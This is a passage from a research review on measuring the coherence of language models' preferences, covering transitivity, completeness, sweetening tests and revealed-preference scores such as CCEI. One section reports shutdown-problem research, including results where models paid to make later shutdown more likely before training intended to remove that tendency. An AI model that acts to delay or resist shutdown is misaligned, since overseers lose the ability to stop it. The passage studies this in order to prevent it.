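3. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, with as many answers per pair as the real data.
4. Compute the average shortfall from the strong condition in the real data and in each simulation. If the real shortfall exceeds nearly all the simulated ones, one ranking with equal noise is an unlikely explanation.

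Nearly every combination of model and task failed the test. Wording and position bias do not explain the failures, because Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order and still found significant violations. The test's weak point is its second step, which uses average win rates to approximate the underlying utilities, and this approximation works best when the items are close in value.

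The violations vary far more in size than in statistical significance. The table gives the average shortfall beyond what the simulations predict, in percentage points, for an older and a newer model from each of two families. Each figure is the median over the eight combinations.

| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
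| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 |

The newer Gemma does better than the older one on all three tasks. The newer Qwen is almost perfectly consistent about city populations, but its moral choices depart from the strong condition more than twice as far as its predecessor's. Two model families are too few to show whether more capable models are more consistent, but these results suggest that the answer may differ by subject.

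### How consistent rankings can produce a cycle

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each of them free of cycles. The idea goes back to a paradox of voting that the French philosopher Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three voters rank the drinks as follows:

- Voter 1: tea, coffee, water
- Voter 2: coffee, water, tea
- Voter 3: water, tea, coffee

Among three voters, tea beats coffee two to one, coffee beats water two to one, and water beats tea two to one. The majority's preferences are circular, even though no individual voter's are.

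Suppose a language model picks one of these three rankings at random each time it answers. It will choose tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea, each two-thirds of the time. If we ask about each pair once, its answers will form a cycle a third of the time, which is more often than if it tossed a coin for each answer. This model would have real preferences, even though a high cycle rate is usually taken to mean that a model has none. Chawla and colleagues think models could mix rankings like this because they learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the ratings of many annotators.

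To test the idea, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own weight and its own chance of being ignored in favor of a random choice. They held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The comparison did not include a single ranking with unequal noise, so some of the gain may come from the limits of the Bradley–Terry model. Chawla and colleagues note that correlated noise could look like a mixture, and that nobody has yet checked the inferred rankings against the models' reasoning or internal activity.

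The number of rankings needed differed widely between models. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one, which favors sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals.

A model that needs several rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values, because some models also needed more than one ranking for questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking puts Denver 41st among the 50 cities by population, while two less common rankings put it third. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. In this case, the cycles come from the model's unstable belief about Denver's population. Triples that include Denver violate the strong condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples.

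A mixture can also have no effect on the cycle rate. Suppose a model follows the ranking tea, coffee, water 70% of the time and the exact reverse 30% of the time. It then picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water 70% of the time each. The majority choices form a ranking, and even the strong condition holds, yet three users in ten get an answer based on the opposite preferences. Fitting a utility model does reveal a discrepancy, because a Bradley–Terry model that gives 70% for each neighboring pair would predict about 84% for tea over water, not the observed 70%.

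## Is a model that wavers indifferent, undecided or noisy?

A model that picks tea over coffee in half of its answers may be indifferent between them, have a preferential gap, or have a slight preference that noise or position bias hides. Only a preferential gap violates completeness, but all three could produce the same answers.

It is easy to misjudge why a model wavers. *Sparks of Rationality* offered models a prize for drawing a red ball, either from an urn in which half the balls were red or from one with an unknown mix. Most models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time. Olmo3-7B Instruct seemed indifferent, but its choices mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the urns.

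### Three scores called completeness

The three completeness scores can rate the same model differently. Mazeika and colleagues use average confidence, so a model that picks tea over coffee 90% of the time gets 90% for that pair. An indifferent model picks each drink half the time and gets 50%, the lowest possible score, even though it satisfies the completeness axiom.

Buchanan and Foster score the probability that a model gives a permitted answer. They acknowledge that the traditional axiom is about whether an agent can rank its options, and describe their own version as adherence to the menu. No model can score 100% at a temperature above zero, because the rule that turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities gives every token some probability. Lowering the temperature usually raises the score without changing any preference. A model also loses as much of its score for starting to write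 "It depends" as for starting to write "I prefer A".

*Sparks of Rationality* presents the options in both orders and fails a model that changes its choice or calls them undecidable or incomparable. One question offers $100 today or $105 tomorrow and permits the answers "A", "B" and "Indifferent". Calling the options incomparable does violate the completeness axiom, but position bias doesn't, since a biased model may still have a ranking. A model that answers "Indifferent" in both orders should pass, but it is unclear whether it does.

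The table shows the three scores for five imaginary models that can answer only "A" or "B". The confidence column pools the answers from both orders.

| Imaginary model | Complete preferences? | Average confidence | Answers within the menu | Same option in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a firm ranking | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Has firm but circular preferences | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
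| Is indifferent and tosses a coin | Yes | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Has a gap and tosses a coin | No | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Has a slight preference but always answers "A" | Yes | 50% | 100% | 0% |

No score distinguishes the indifferent model from the one with a gap, although only the one with a gap violates the axiom.

*Sparks of Rationality* also tests the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. To test continuity, it offers the model a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with some probability and $10 otherwise. As the probability of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, the model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt tells the model to maximize its money. A pass therefore shows that the model can follow an instruction and compare gambles, but not that its own preferences satisfy the axioms.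 Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often. Compliance fell modestly when the researchers induced an emotion such as fear or anger, either through the prompt or by changing the model's internal activity.

### Letting a model decline to choose

A forced choice doesn't let a model answer "they are equal" or "I can't rank them", which would distinguish indifference from a gap in its preferences. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as additional answers.

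They ranked 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways for each model. For the stated ranking, they asked the model which of two values matters more. For the revealed ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which it had to choose between actions that serve different values. They then computed the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

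When the models could decline to choose between two values, they did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", and Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases. Llama models mostly kept choosing one side. Some versions of Mistral-3-8B declined almost every time on the dilemmas.

Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out when they built the rankings. The two rankings matched better when models could give neutral answers about their stated values but not in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, presumably because a model that is allowed to decline gives a verdict only where it has a fairly strong preference. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, partly because declining can leave too few verdicts to rank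 the values. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that declines 90% of them leaves 12 verdicts, and at least 15 are needed to link 16 values in one ranking. The dilemmas supply more comparisons, but a model that declines nearly all of them also leaves too few verdicts.

Whether more capable models appear to have better-matched rankings also depends on which answers are permitted. Mahajan and colleagues tested this on the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation between capability and how well the rankings matched was −0.20 when models had to make every choice, 0.58 when they could decline the stated comparisons, and −0.04 when they could always decline. Only the 0.58 is statistically significant (p = 0.02), and an ordinary correlation on the same data is 0.42, which is not significant (p = 0.11).

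These results show that forced choices produce verdicts that many models would not otherwise give. They don't show how many of the neutral answers reflect gaps in the models' preferences. Mahajan and colleagues pool "Equal Preference" with "Depends", although ranking two values equally satisfies completeness. "Depends" is also a sensible answer to an underspecified question. Someone with complete preferences over actual situations could still refuse to say whether truthfulness matters more than privacy in general.

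A model may also report indifference for reasons unrelated to how much it values the options. *Sparks of Rationality* includes the reasoning of a model that had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. The model produced a long discussion of whether the right answer was "Indifferent", since an AI can't receive money, before choosing $30. When prompted to act angry, it answered "Indifferent", reasoning that an angry person would be too upset to care.

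### The sweetening test

In a sweetening test, the experimenter makes one option slightly better and checks whether the model's choice responds, so the test doesn't rely on how the model describes itself. The idea comes from the small-improvement argument in philosophy. In the 1980s, Joseph Raz argued that two options cannot be compared if neither is better than the other and some third option is better than only one of them.

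In Ruth Chang's version, from *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), someone finds that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of jasmine tea. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea, but not necessarily better than the coffee. If the coffee and the original tea were equally good, the more fragrant tea would have to be better than the coffee too, because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. So the coffee and the original tea are not equally good. Chang concludes that they are "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Raz holds that such options can't be compared, but both cases are gaps in a record of preferences.

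If A and B are equal in value and A+ is better than A, then A+ must also be better than B. For a language model, we have to restate this in probabilities. Suppose the model picks A over B 50% of the time and A+ over A 90% of the time. If all options have the same amount of noise, the even split means that A and B have the same average value. A+ is then as far above B as it is above A, so the model should also pick A+ over B about 90% of the time. If it does so only 55% of the time, the improvement matters much less against B than against A, which points to a gap.

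Unequal noise could also explain the 55%, but in Thurstone's model the noise in B would need to be about 14 times as large as the noise in A and A+.

A more serious alternative is that A and A+ share noise. If a model's taste for tea varies from one answer to the next, both teas gain and lose value together. The better tea then beats the plain one nearly every time, but either tea beats coffee only about half the time, even though each drink has a fixed average value. Testing a series of larger improvements to A can help separate the explanations. If the noise is shared, A+ should win steadily more often against B as it improves. If there is a gap, its win rate should stay near 50% for a while before it rises.

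A mixture of rankings, like those that Chawla and colleagues fitted, can look exactly like a gap. Suppose a model follows the ranking A+, A, B in half of its answers and B, A+, A in the other half. It always picks A+ over A, and it picks B half the time against either of them. A gap may even consist of such a mixture. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that an agent that satisfies suitable versions of the other expected utility axioms, but not completeness, can be represented by a set of utility functions. The agent ranks one option at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. A model that used one of these functions at random for each answer would waver only between options that the functions rank differently.

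The test needs about 194 independent answers to tell a true rate of 60% from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 answers, the chance of detection is only about 13%. Telling 55% from 90% takes about a dozen answers, so a strong sweetener can be tested with a small sample. With a strong sweetener, the initial split also doesn't have to be exactly even. If the model picked A over B 60% of the time instead of 50%, the Bradley–Terry prediction for A+ over B would rise only from 90% to 93%. A weak sweetener, which beats the original 60% of the time, needs the larger sample, but it is the better test for a narrow gap because a strong sweetener may be enough to settle the choice.

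Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) is about how someone with a gap in their preferences should choose under uncertainty. In his example, you have no preference between two prizes, A and B, and adding a dollar to either would not change that. A coin toss decides which prize goes in which of two closed boxes, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. One reason to choose the left box is that it offers the same chances of the same prizes, plus a dollar. The argument against is that however the coin landed, you would have no preference between the boxes if you could see inside them. Hare recommends taking the left box.

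### Improving an option in seven steps

*Incoherent Values?* cites Hare for the idea of improving an option and applies it on a large scale. The study took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. To pass, a ladder had to meet several tests using another model, GPT-5.5, which had to prefer the higher step in at least 95% of pairs and put the seven shuffled steps back in the intended order. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed.

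The models under test then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair and in both orders. Each ladder and statement together give a curve of seven win rates, so there are 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass, but if the fifth were 48%, the curve would fail because the model would choose a better version of the outcome less often than a worse one.

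Across 16 configurations, each a model with reasoning switched on or off, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models picked the higher (better) one 97% of the time on average. Their failures therefore came mostly from inconsistency between comparisons rather than disagreement about the order of the steps.

The table shows the six models that the study tested both with and without reasoning. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant trend across the seven steps.

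| Model | Curves that never fall: reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant trend: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

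Within the GPT-5.4 family, the pass rate does not rise steadily with size. The medium-sized Mini does better than the full model, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, passes on 60.0% of curves, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. *Incoherent Values?* takes this as evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with capability. Reasoning raises the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points. It makes little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and GLM-4.5 does worse with it.

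But a flat curve also passes, even though it shows no response to improvement. A model that rejects all seven versions of an outcome every time passes because its win rate stays at 0% and never falls, and a model that always accepts them passes with a constant 100%. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would pass on only about one curve in 500, since seven random win rates are very unlikely to come out in order. The pass rate therefore rises when win rates get stuck at 0% or 100%.

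Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest pass rate, and *Incoherent Values?* describes its average win rates as notably flat from the lowest step to the highest. In all six models, reasoning reduces the share of curves with a significant trend, even where it raises the pass rate. Across the 16 configurations, the two measures have a correlation of −0.54. Part of the gain in pass rate from reasoning may come from firmer verdicts that no longer respond to the steps. The gain may still be real in another sense, since a flat curve contains no reversals. A flat curve is also reasonable if the other statement is far better or worse than every step of the ladder.

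For the same reason, the pass rate can't detect gaps. In the philosophers' test, a choice that stays the same when an option is improved is evidence of a gap, but the pass rate counts it as coherent. To look for gaps with these ladders, one would select the statements that beat the middle step about half the time and check whether their win rate changes at the steps above and below it.

The study also ran all 20 trials per pair at temperature zero, where a model that answers without reasoning nearly always repeats itself. For such a model, ten trials in each order provide little more than two observations. This may help to explain the 10.1% pass rate of the GLM-4.5 base model, which has had no training as an assistant. The researchers scored it from its internal probabilities. If they used these directly as win rates, a curve could fail because of a dip far too small to change an answer.

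Pass rates also vary by subject. With reasoning on, they average 89% for outcomes about life and species, 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. *Incoherent Values?* suggests that models reproduce real disagreement about religion and freedom in their training text. That is plausible, but few ladders remained after the checks: one on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species.

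### Why some researchers want preferential gaps

Most work on coherence treats a gap as a defect, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to train gaps into AI systems so that they do not resist being shut down. *The Shutdown Problem* describes the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

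Thornley had earlier proved a theorem that makes this look difficult. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out its assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer, that it prefers a higher chance of a better lottery, and that it plans by working backward from its last choice. Such an agent will try to stay on if it expects to achieve more while running, and will try to get itself shut down if it expects to do better by being off.

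The theorem also assumes complete preferences, and the sweetening test shows why that matters. If an agent with complete preferences doesn't care whether it runs for a short or a long time, it must be exactly indifferent. Even a slight improvement to what it could achieve by running longer would then give it a reason to avoid shutdown. If its preferences instead had a gap between the two options, it would still have no preference after that improvement.

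Thornley therefore proposes agents that have preferences between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between two that end at different times, however good either is. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. One pair of options isn't enough to tell a gap from indifference under this definition, but a series of sweetened options is.

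Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent can choose at random between a short and a long run without also resisting shutdown at random, because no action in the real world settles when shutdown will happen. Resisting might leave a 1% chance of early shutdown and allowing it a 99% chance, but a competent agent never rules out either time completely. It is therefore choosing between lotteries over the same possible shutdown times, and it can prefer one of those lotteries to another.

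Their argument then relies on the principle that an agent with no preference among outcomes won't pay to change the odds of getting them. Imagine an ice cream shop that gives each customer a free cone and spins a wheel to pick the flavor. For a dollar, the server will tilt the wheel toward a flavor of your choice. If you have no preference among the flavors, you keep the dollar. Likewise, an agent with no preference among shutdown times won't pay to make a later one more likely. The principle also supports taking the dollar in Hare's boxes, since leaving it makes you a dollar poorer whichever prize you get. Thornley and colleagues defend the principle by pointing out that an agent that pays to shift the odds could have shifted them for free, by choosing differently when it had a free choice between the same outcomes.

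*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger version of the resulting rule. The agent with gaps adds up its expected scores for each possible shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. Suppose it would score 10 points if shut down early and 20 if shut down late, and late shutdown has a probability of 20%. It can raise that probability to 90% by giving up one point in either case. Its expected score would rise from 12 to 18, so an agent that maximizes expected score accepts this trade. The agent with gaps refuses it because it compares 10 + 20 with 9 + 19.

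The argument applies only to resistance that requires the agent to give something up. If the agent could resist shutdown without giving anything up, these principles would allow it to do so at random. Thornley and colleagues consider their conditions plausible for advanced agents but call the argument somewhat speculative. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that gaps in an agent's preferences leave it open to bad trades, but *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems to the contrary.

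### Training an agent to have gaps

Ordinary training rewards the best action and so tends to produce firm choices. Thornley and colleagues instead pay less for repeating the same length of run. An agent moves around a small grid, collects coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier attempts. On attempt i, the reward for a coin of value c is

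reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where a is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, here 0.9. With two lengths, an agent that has picked the long run ten times in a row gets 59% of the normal reward for picking it again and 169% for picking the short one. Since it can't remember what it did before, it can't deliberately alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose the length at random, with equal probabilities, and then collect as much as possible.

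The paper uses entropy to measure how random the agent's choice is. With two lengths, entropy is 1 bit for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 for always choosing the same length. In the main example, agents trained with the new reward had an entropy of 0.99 and collected 90% of the coin value available for the length they chose. Agents trained with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button, so their entropy was only 0.20, and they collected 94% of the available coin value.

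Another experiment resembles a sweetening test, although the researchers trained new agents for each version. One length of run led to a coin worth 1, and the other to a coin whose value they varied from 0.01 to 100. They no longer divided the reward by m, so the difference in value counted in full. The entropy stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so even a tenfold difference in reward did not produce a firm choice. But at an entropy of 0.5, the agents could still have favoured one length by 89% to 11%. The gap is therefore less clear-cut than in the theory, where improving one option would not change the choice.

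Neural-network agents learned the same behavior and applied it to unfamiliar grids. Cullen and colleagues trained them with two standard methods and tested them on 200 grids based on new designs. The agents scored about 0.75 on entropy and collected 11% to 18% more of the available coins than ordinary agents did. The researchers had not expected this advantage, and suggest that random choices keep an agent from memorizing its training grids.

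An updated account of this work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, extends the method to two language models. The training questions offered a good and a bad option for a short run and the same for a long run. The researchers then gave the models 500 questions of a new kind, in which a model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for each shutdown time. Doing so always raised its expected score, as in the example with 10 and 20 points.

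| Measure | Qwen3-8B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Share of questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The change carried over to a kind of question that the models had not met in training. For Qwen, added randomness alone does not explain it, because that would have moved the 62% toward 50% but not below it. But under the theory such an agent never pays, and a model that draws its answers from these probabilities would still pay in more than a fifth of cases. The questions also only described choices about points, and nobody was going to shut the model down.

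Further questions tested whether the models had learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown. Qwen still favored delaying shutdown when this improved its score for every shutdown time, and it split almost evenly between delaying and not delaying when the delay did not lower its score. Llama had overgeneralized and was reluctant to delay shutdown even when this improved its score for every shutdown time.

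Qwen's new wavering would lower two of its three completeness scores. When it chose between a short and a long run, its confidence fell from nearly 100% to about 50%, and its answers would now often change if the options were swapped. It still chose a good option over a bad one of the same length almost every time. An average over all pairs would show a loss of coherence, even though the model wavers only where its trainers wanted it to.

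## How do economists score consistent choice?

The experiments so far mostly offered a model two options at a time. Economists often give a person a budget and a list of prices instead, and record what the person buys. The person chooses each purchase over everything else they could have afforded, so a few dozen purchases provide many comparisons.

### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

Suppose an agent has 10 coins a day to spend on tea and coffee. On Monday, a packet of tea costs 1 coin and a packet of coffee costs 2, and the agent buys 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee. On Tuesday, tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, and the agent buys 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee. Each purchase uses all 10 coins.

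On Monday, the agent could have bought Tuesday's bundle for 8 coins. Monday's bundle is therefore revealed preferred to Tuesday's, meaning the agent chose Monday's bundle when it could afford the other. The preference is strict because Tuesday's bundle would have left 2 coins for more tea or coffee. But on Tuesday, Monday's bundle would have cost 8 coins, so Tuesday's bundle is also strictly revealed preferred to Monday's.

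Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of purchases reveals bundle A to be at least as good as bundle B, the agent must never have chosen B when A was cheaper. The chain can have any length, so the axiom also rules out cycles that run through many purchases.

In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the purchases maximize some utility function that rises with the amount of each good. *Revealed Rationality* gives the form of the theorem that a computer can check. For each purchase t, we look for a utility u(t) and a positive number λ(t), the value of an extra coin, such that for every other purchase s

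u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the prices of t)

For the tea and coffee drinker, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 on both days. Tuesday's utility must therefore be at least 2λ(Monday) below Monday's, and Monday's at least 2λ(Tuesday) below Tuesday's. No numbers can meet both conditions.

An agent can fail this test, even though any behavior maximizes some utility function, because the theorem restricts the utility function in two ways. The function can depend only on the amounts of tea and coffee, so "4 packets of coffee at Monday's prices" does not count as a separate option. It must also rise with those amounts, which excludes a function that ranks all bundles equally. Either assumption can be wrong about a particular agent. For example, someone who takes a high price as a sign of quality might sensibly buy more coffee on the day it is expensive.

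### From a verdict to a score

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and one small inconsistency in 25 purchases is enough to fail. Economists usually score consistency with the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. To compute it, we count a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the violations disappear. With e = 0.9, the tea and coffee drinker has 9 coins a day in the test and could still have bought the other bundle with a coin left over, so the violation remains. With e = 0.8, the other bundle costs exactly the 8 coins available, so neither preference is strict, GARP holds, and the CCEI is 0.8.

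The money pump index instead adds up the savings around the cycle and divides them by total spending. The agent could have saved 2 coins each day by taking the other bundle, so the index is 4/20 = 0.2. A trader who bought each bundle on its cheap day and sold it to the agent on its expensive day would make the same 4 coins.

Two other indices treat the purchases separately. The Houtman–Maks index is the share of purchases in the largest group that satisfies GARP. Here it is one half. The Varian index reduces each day's budget by a separate amount and combines the smallest reductions that remove the violations.

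Many studies take a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the agent wasted 20% of its money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that this is a mistake, since "waste" implies a goal that the agent could have reached for less, and no utility function fits the agent's choices. In one of Echenique's examples, an agent buys two different bundles for 1 each, when the other bundle would have cost 0.5 in one case and 0.8 in the other. The CCEI is 0.8 because breaking the weaker of the two comparisons ends the cycle. But swapping the purchases would save 0.7 out of 2, so the money pump index is 0.35.

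The CCEI also doesn't measure how often an agent contradicts itself. Echenique imagines two shoppers who each have two utility functions, much like the models that seemed to draw on several rankings. Alice uses the same function in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. The Houtman–Maks index separates them, because we have to drop one of Alice's ten purchases and five of Bob's to make the rest consistent. Echenique recommends reporting several indices.

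### Tests that random choices pass

A high score means little if almost any choices would earn one. In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking for this by simulating agents that pick a random point on each budget line and counting how many violate GARP. The more agents that violate GARP, the more power the test has.

The test is weak with only Monday's and Tuesday's budgets. An agent violates GARP only if it could have afforded each day's bundle on the other day. On Monday, this means buying at most 3⅓ of a possible 10 packets of tea, which a random chooser does a third of the time. The same is true of coffee on Tuesday, so only one random chooser in nine fails the test.

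The test is even weaker if the budget lines barely cross. If both goods cost 1 coin on Tuesday and the agent has 9.9 coins, the two lines cross near one end, and 99% of random choosers pass. If only the budget changes, the lines never cross and nobody can fail.

Using many budgets that cross solves this problem, but the score still depends on which budgets the agent faces. In another of Echenique's examples, an agent spends 98% of its money on coffee on Monday and 98% on cocoa on Tuesday. If cocoa is cheap on Monday and coffee is cheap on Tuesday, its CCEI is about 0.2. If tea, rather than coffee, is cheap on Tuesday, its choices are consistent. Random choosers would do equally well under both sets of prices, so Bronars's check would not reveal the difference.

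### GPT-3.5 with a budget

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the first budget experiment on a language model. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, divided 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. They repeated this 100 times for each of four pairs of goods: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes.

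The average CCEI was 0.998 for risk, 0.997 for time, 0.997 for sharing and 0.999 for food, slightly above the scores of people who did the same tasks. In each domain, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs had no GARP violations. The test had ample power, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

The scores fell when the format of the question changed slightly. The original prompts gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, which leaves the budgets unchanged, the scores fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. When they offered 11 ready-made divisions of the points, the range was 0.780 to 0.908. They suspect that in an unfamiliar format the model falls back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50" or "all or nothing". Either habit would satisfy GARP if the model always followed it, so the violations must come from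 following it only some of the time.

The model's estimated preferences are another reason for caution. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with a weight for each good and a curvature, which describes how readily the agent replaces one good with the other. The weights were almost exactly equal for all four pairs of goods, and the curvature was always between 0.47 and 0.52. The estimates for human subjects varied far more from one pair to the next. An agent with equal weights and a curvature of 0.5 divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys 3 units of meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, it spends 75% of its points on meat. GPT-3.5 may therefore have applied one arithmetic rule to the numbers in the prompt, whatever the goods were. Such a rule satisfies GARP perfectly, but we could learn little from it about what the model values.

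### Later models and harder formats

Two years later, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two small ones. In the standard version, the model made one decision at a time and could see its earlier ones. A second version put all 25 decisions in one prompt, and a third had the model pick from 21 ready-made divisions. The table gives the average CCEI over 100 runs.

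| Model | Task | One decision at a time | All 25 in one prompt | 21 ready-made options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | Sharing | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sharing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
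| Qwen2.5 7B | Sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

Ready-made options, which had greatly lowered GPT-3.5's scores, made no significant difference to GPT-4o's. Both small models scored clearly lower in the harder formats. Wang, Yao and colleagues think a small model has little room to reason step by step when 25 problems are put in a single prompt. If so, the lower scores may reflect trouble handling that many problems at once rather than less stable preferences.

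They also told the models to act as people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities, levels of education and occupations. None of these roles changed the CCEI significantly.

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports the opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini had an average CCEI of 0.127 when told to be a biotechnology expert and 0.298 when told to be an economist. Two versions without a specialist role scored 0.916 and 0.850. Wen concludes that specializing in one field reduces an agent's general economic rationality.

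The numbers make this hard to accept. Wen lists 88 GARP violations for the biotechnology expert and 99 for one of the versions without a role, so the expert was more consistent by that count. If the count refers to runs, 12 of the expert's 100 runs had no violation. Each of those runs would score 1, so together they would contribute 0.12 of the 0.127 average, leaving the other 88 with scores near zero. If the agent spends a fixed budget in full, a score that low requires some price to fall more than a hundredfold between two rounds. Invalid answers or a processing error would be a simpler explanation. Wen also attributes a CCEI of 0.873 to Chen and colleagues' GPT, which does not match the standard results above. Wang, Yao and colleagues' finding is therefore the better guide for now, though they did not test o1-mini.

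### Budgets for moral opinions

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied the same method to moral judgments. Each of 39 models rated its agreement with five statements from 0 to 5, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society. In 160 further rounds, the model had to choose one of 100 ready-made sets of answers, all of which used up a budget of 12 units. In a typical round, each point of agreement used 2 units for one statement and 1 unit for each of the others. In many rounds, disagreement with some statements used up the budget instead, because a model does not necessarily prefer more agreement to less.

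The scores were very low, from 0.17 to 0.42. Seror regards them as a lower bound, because the 100 options were selected at random and often left out the set of answers that a model would have ranked highest. The study therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated agents that chose at random from the same options. A model passed if at most 5% of these agents scored as high or higher.

Seven of the 39 models passed, including Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest in the study. GPT-4o failed, as did Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest, which did worse than 88% of the random choosers. About two models would pass by luck alone, so some of the seven probably have fairly stable moral preferences, but we can't tell which from this test. Five other models scored below at least 96% of the random choosers, which is also more than we would expect by chance.

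Several models chose "Option 1" in every round, which is the same as choosing at random when the options are shuffled. If "all points to meat" were always listed first, the same habit would produce a perfect CCEI. Position bias can therefore lower or raise the score, depending on whether the researcher shuffles the options.

### Can scores near the ceiling rank models?

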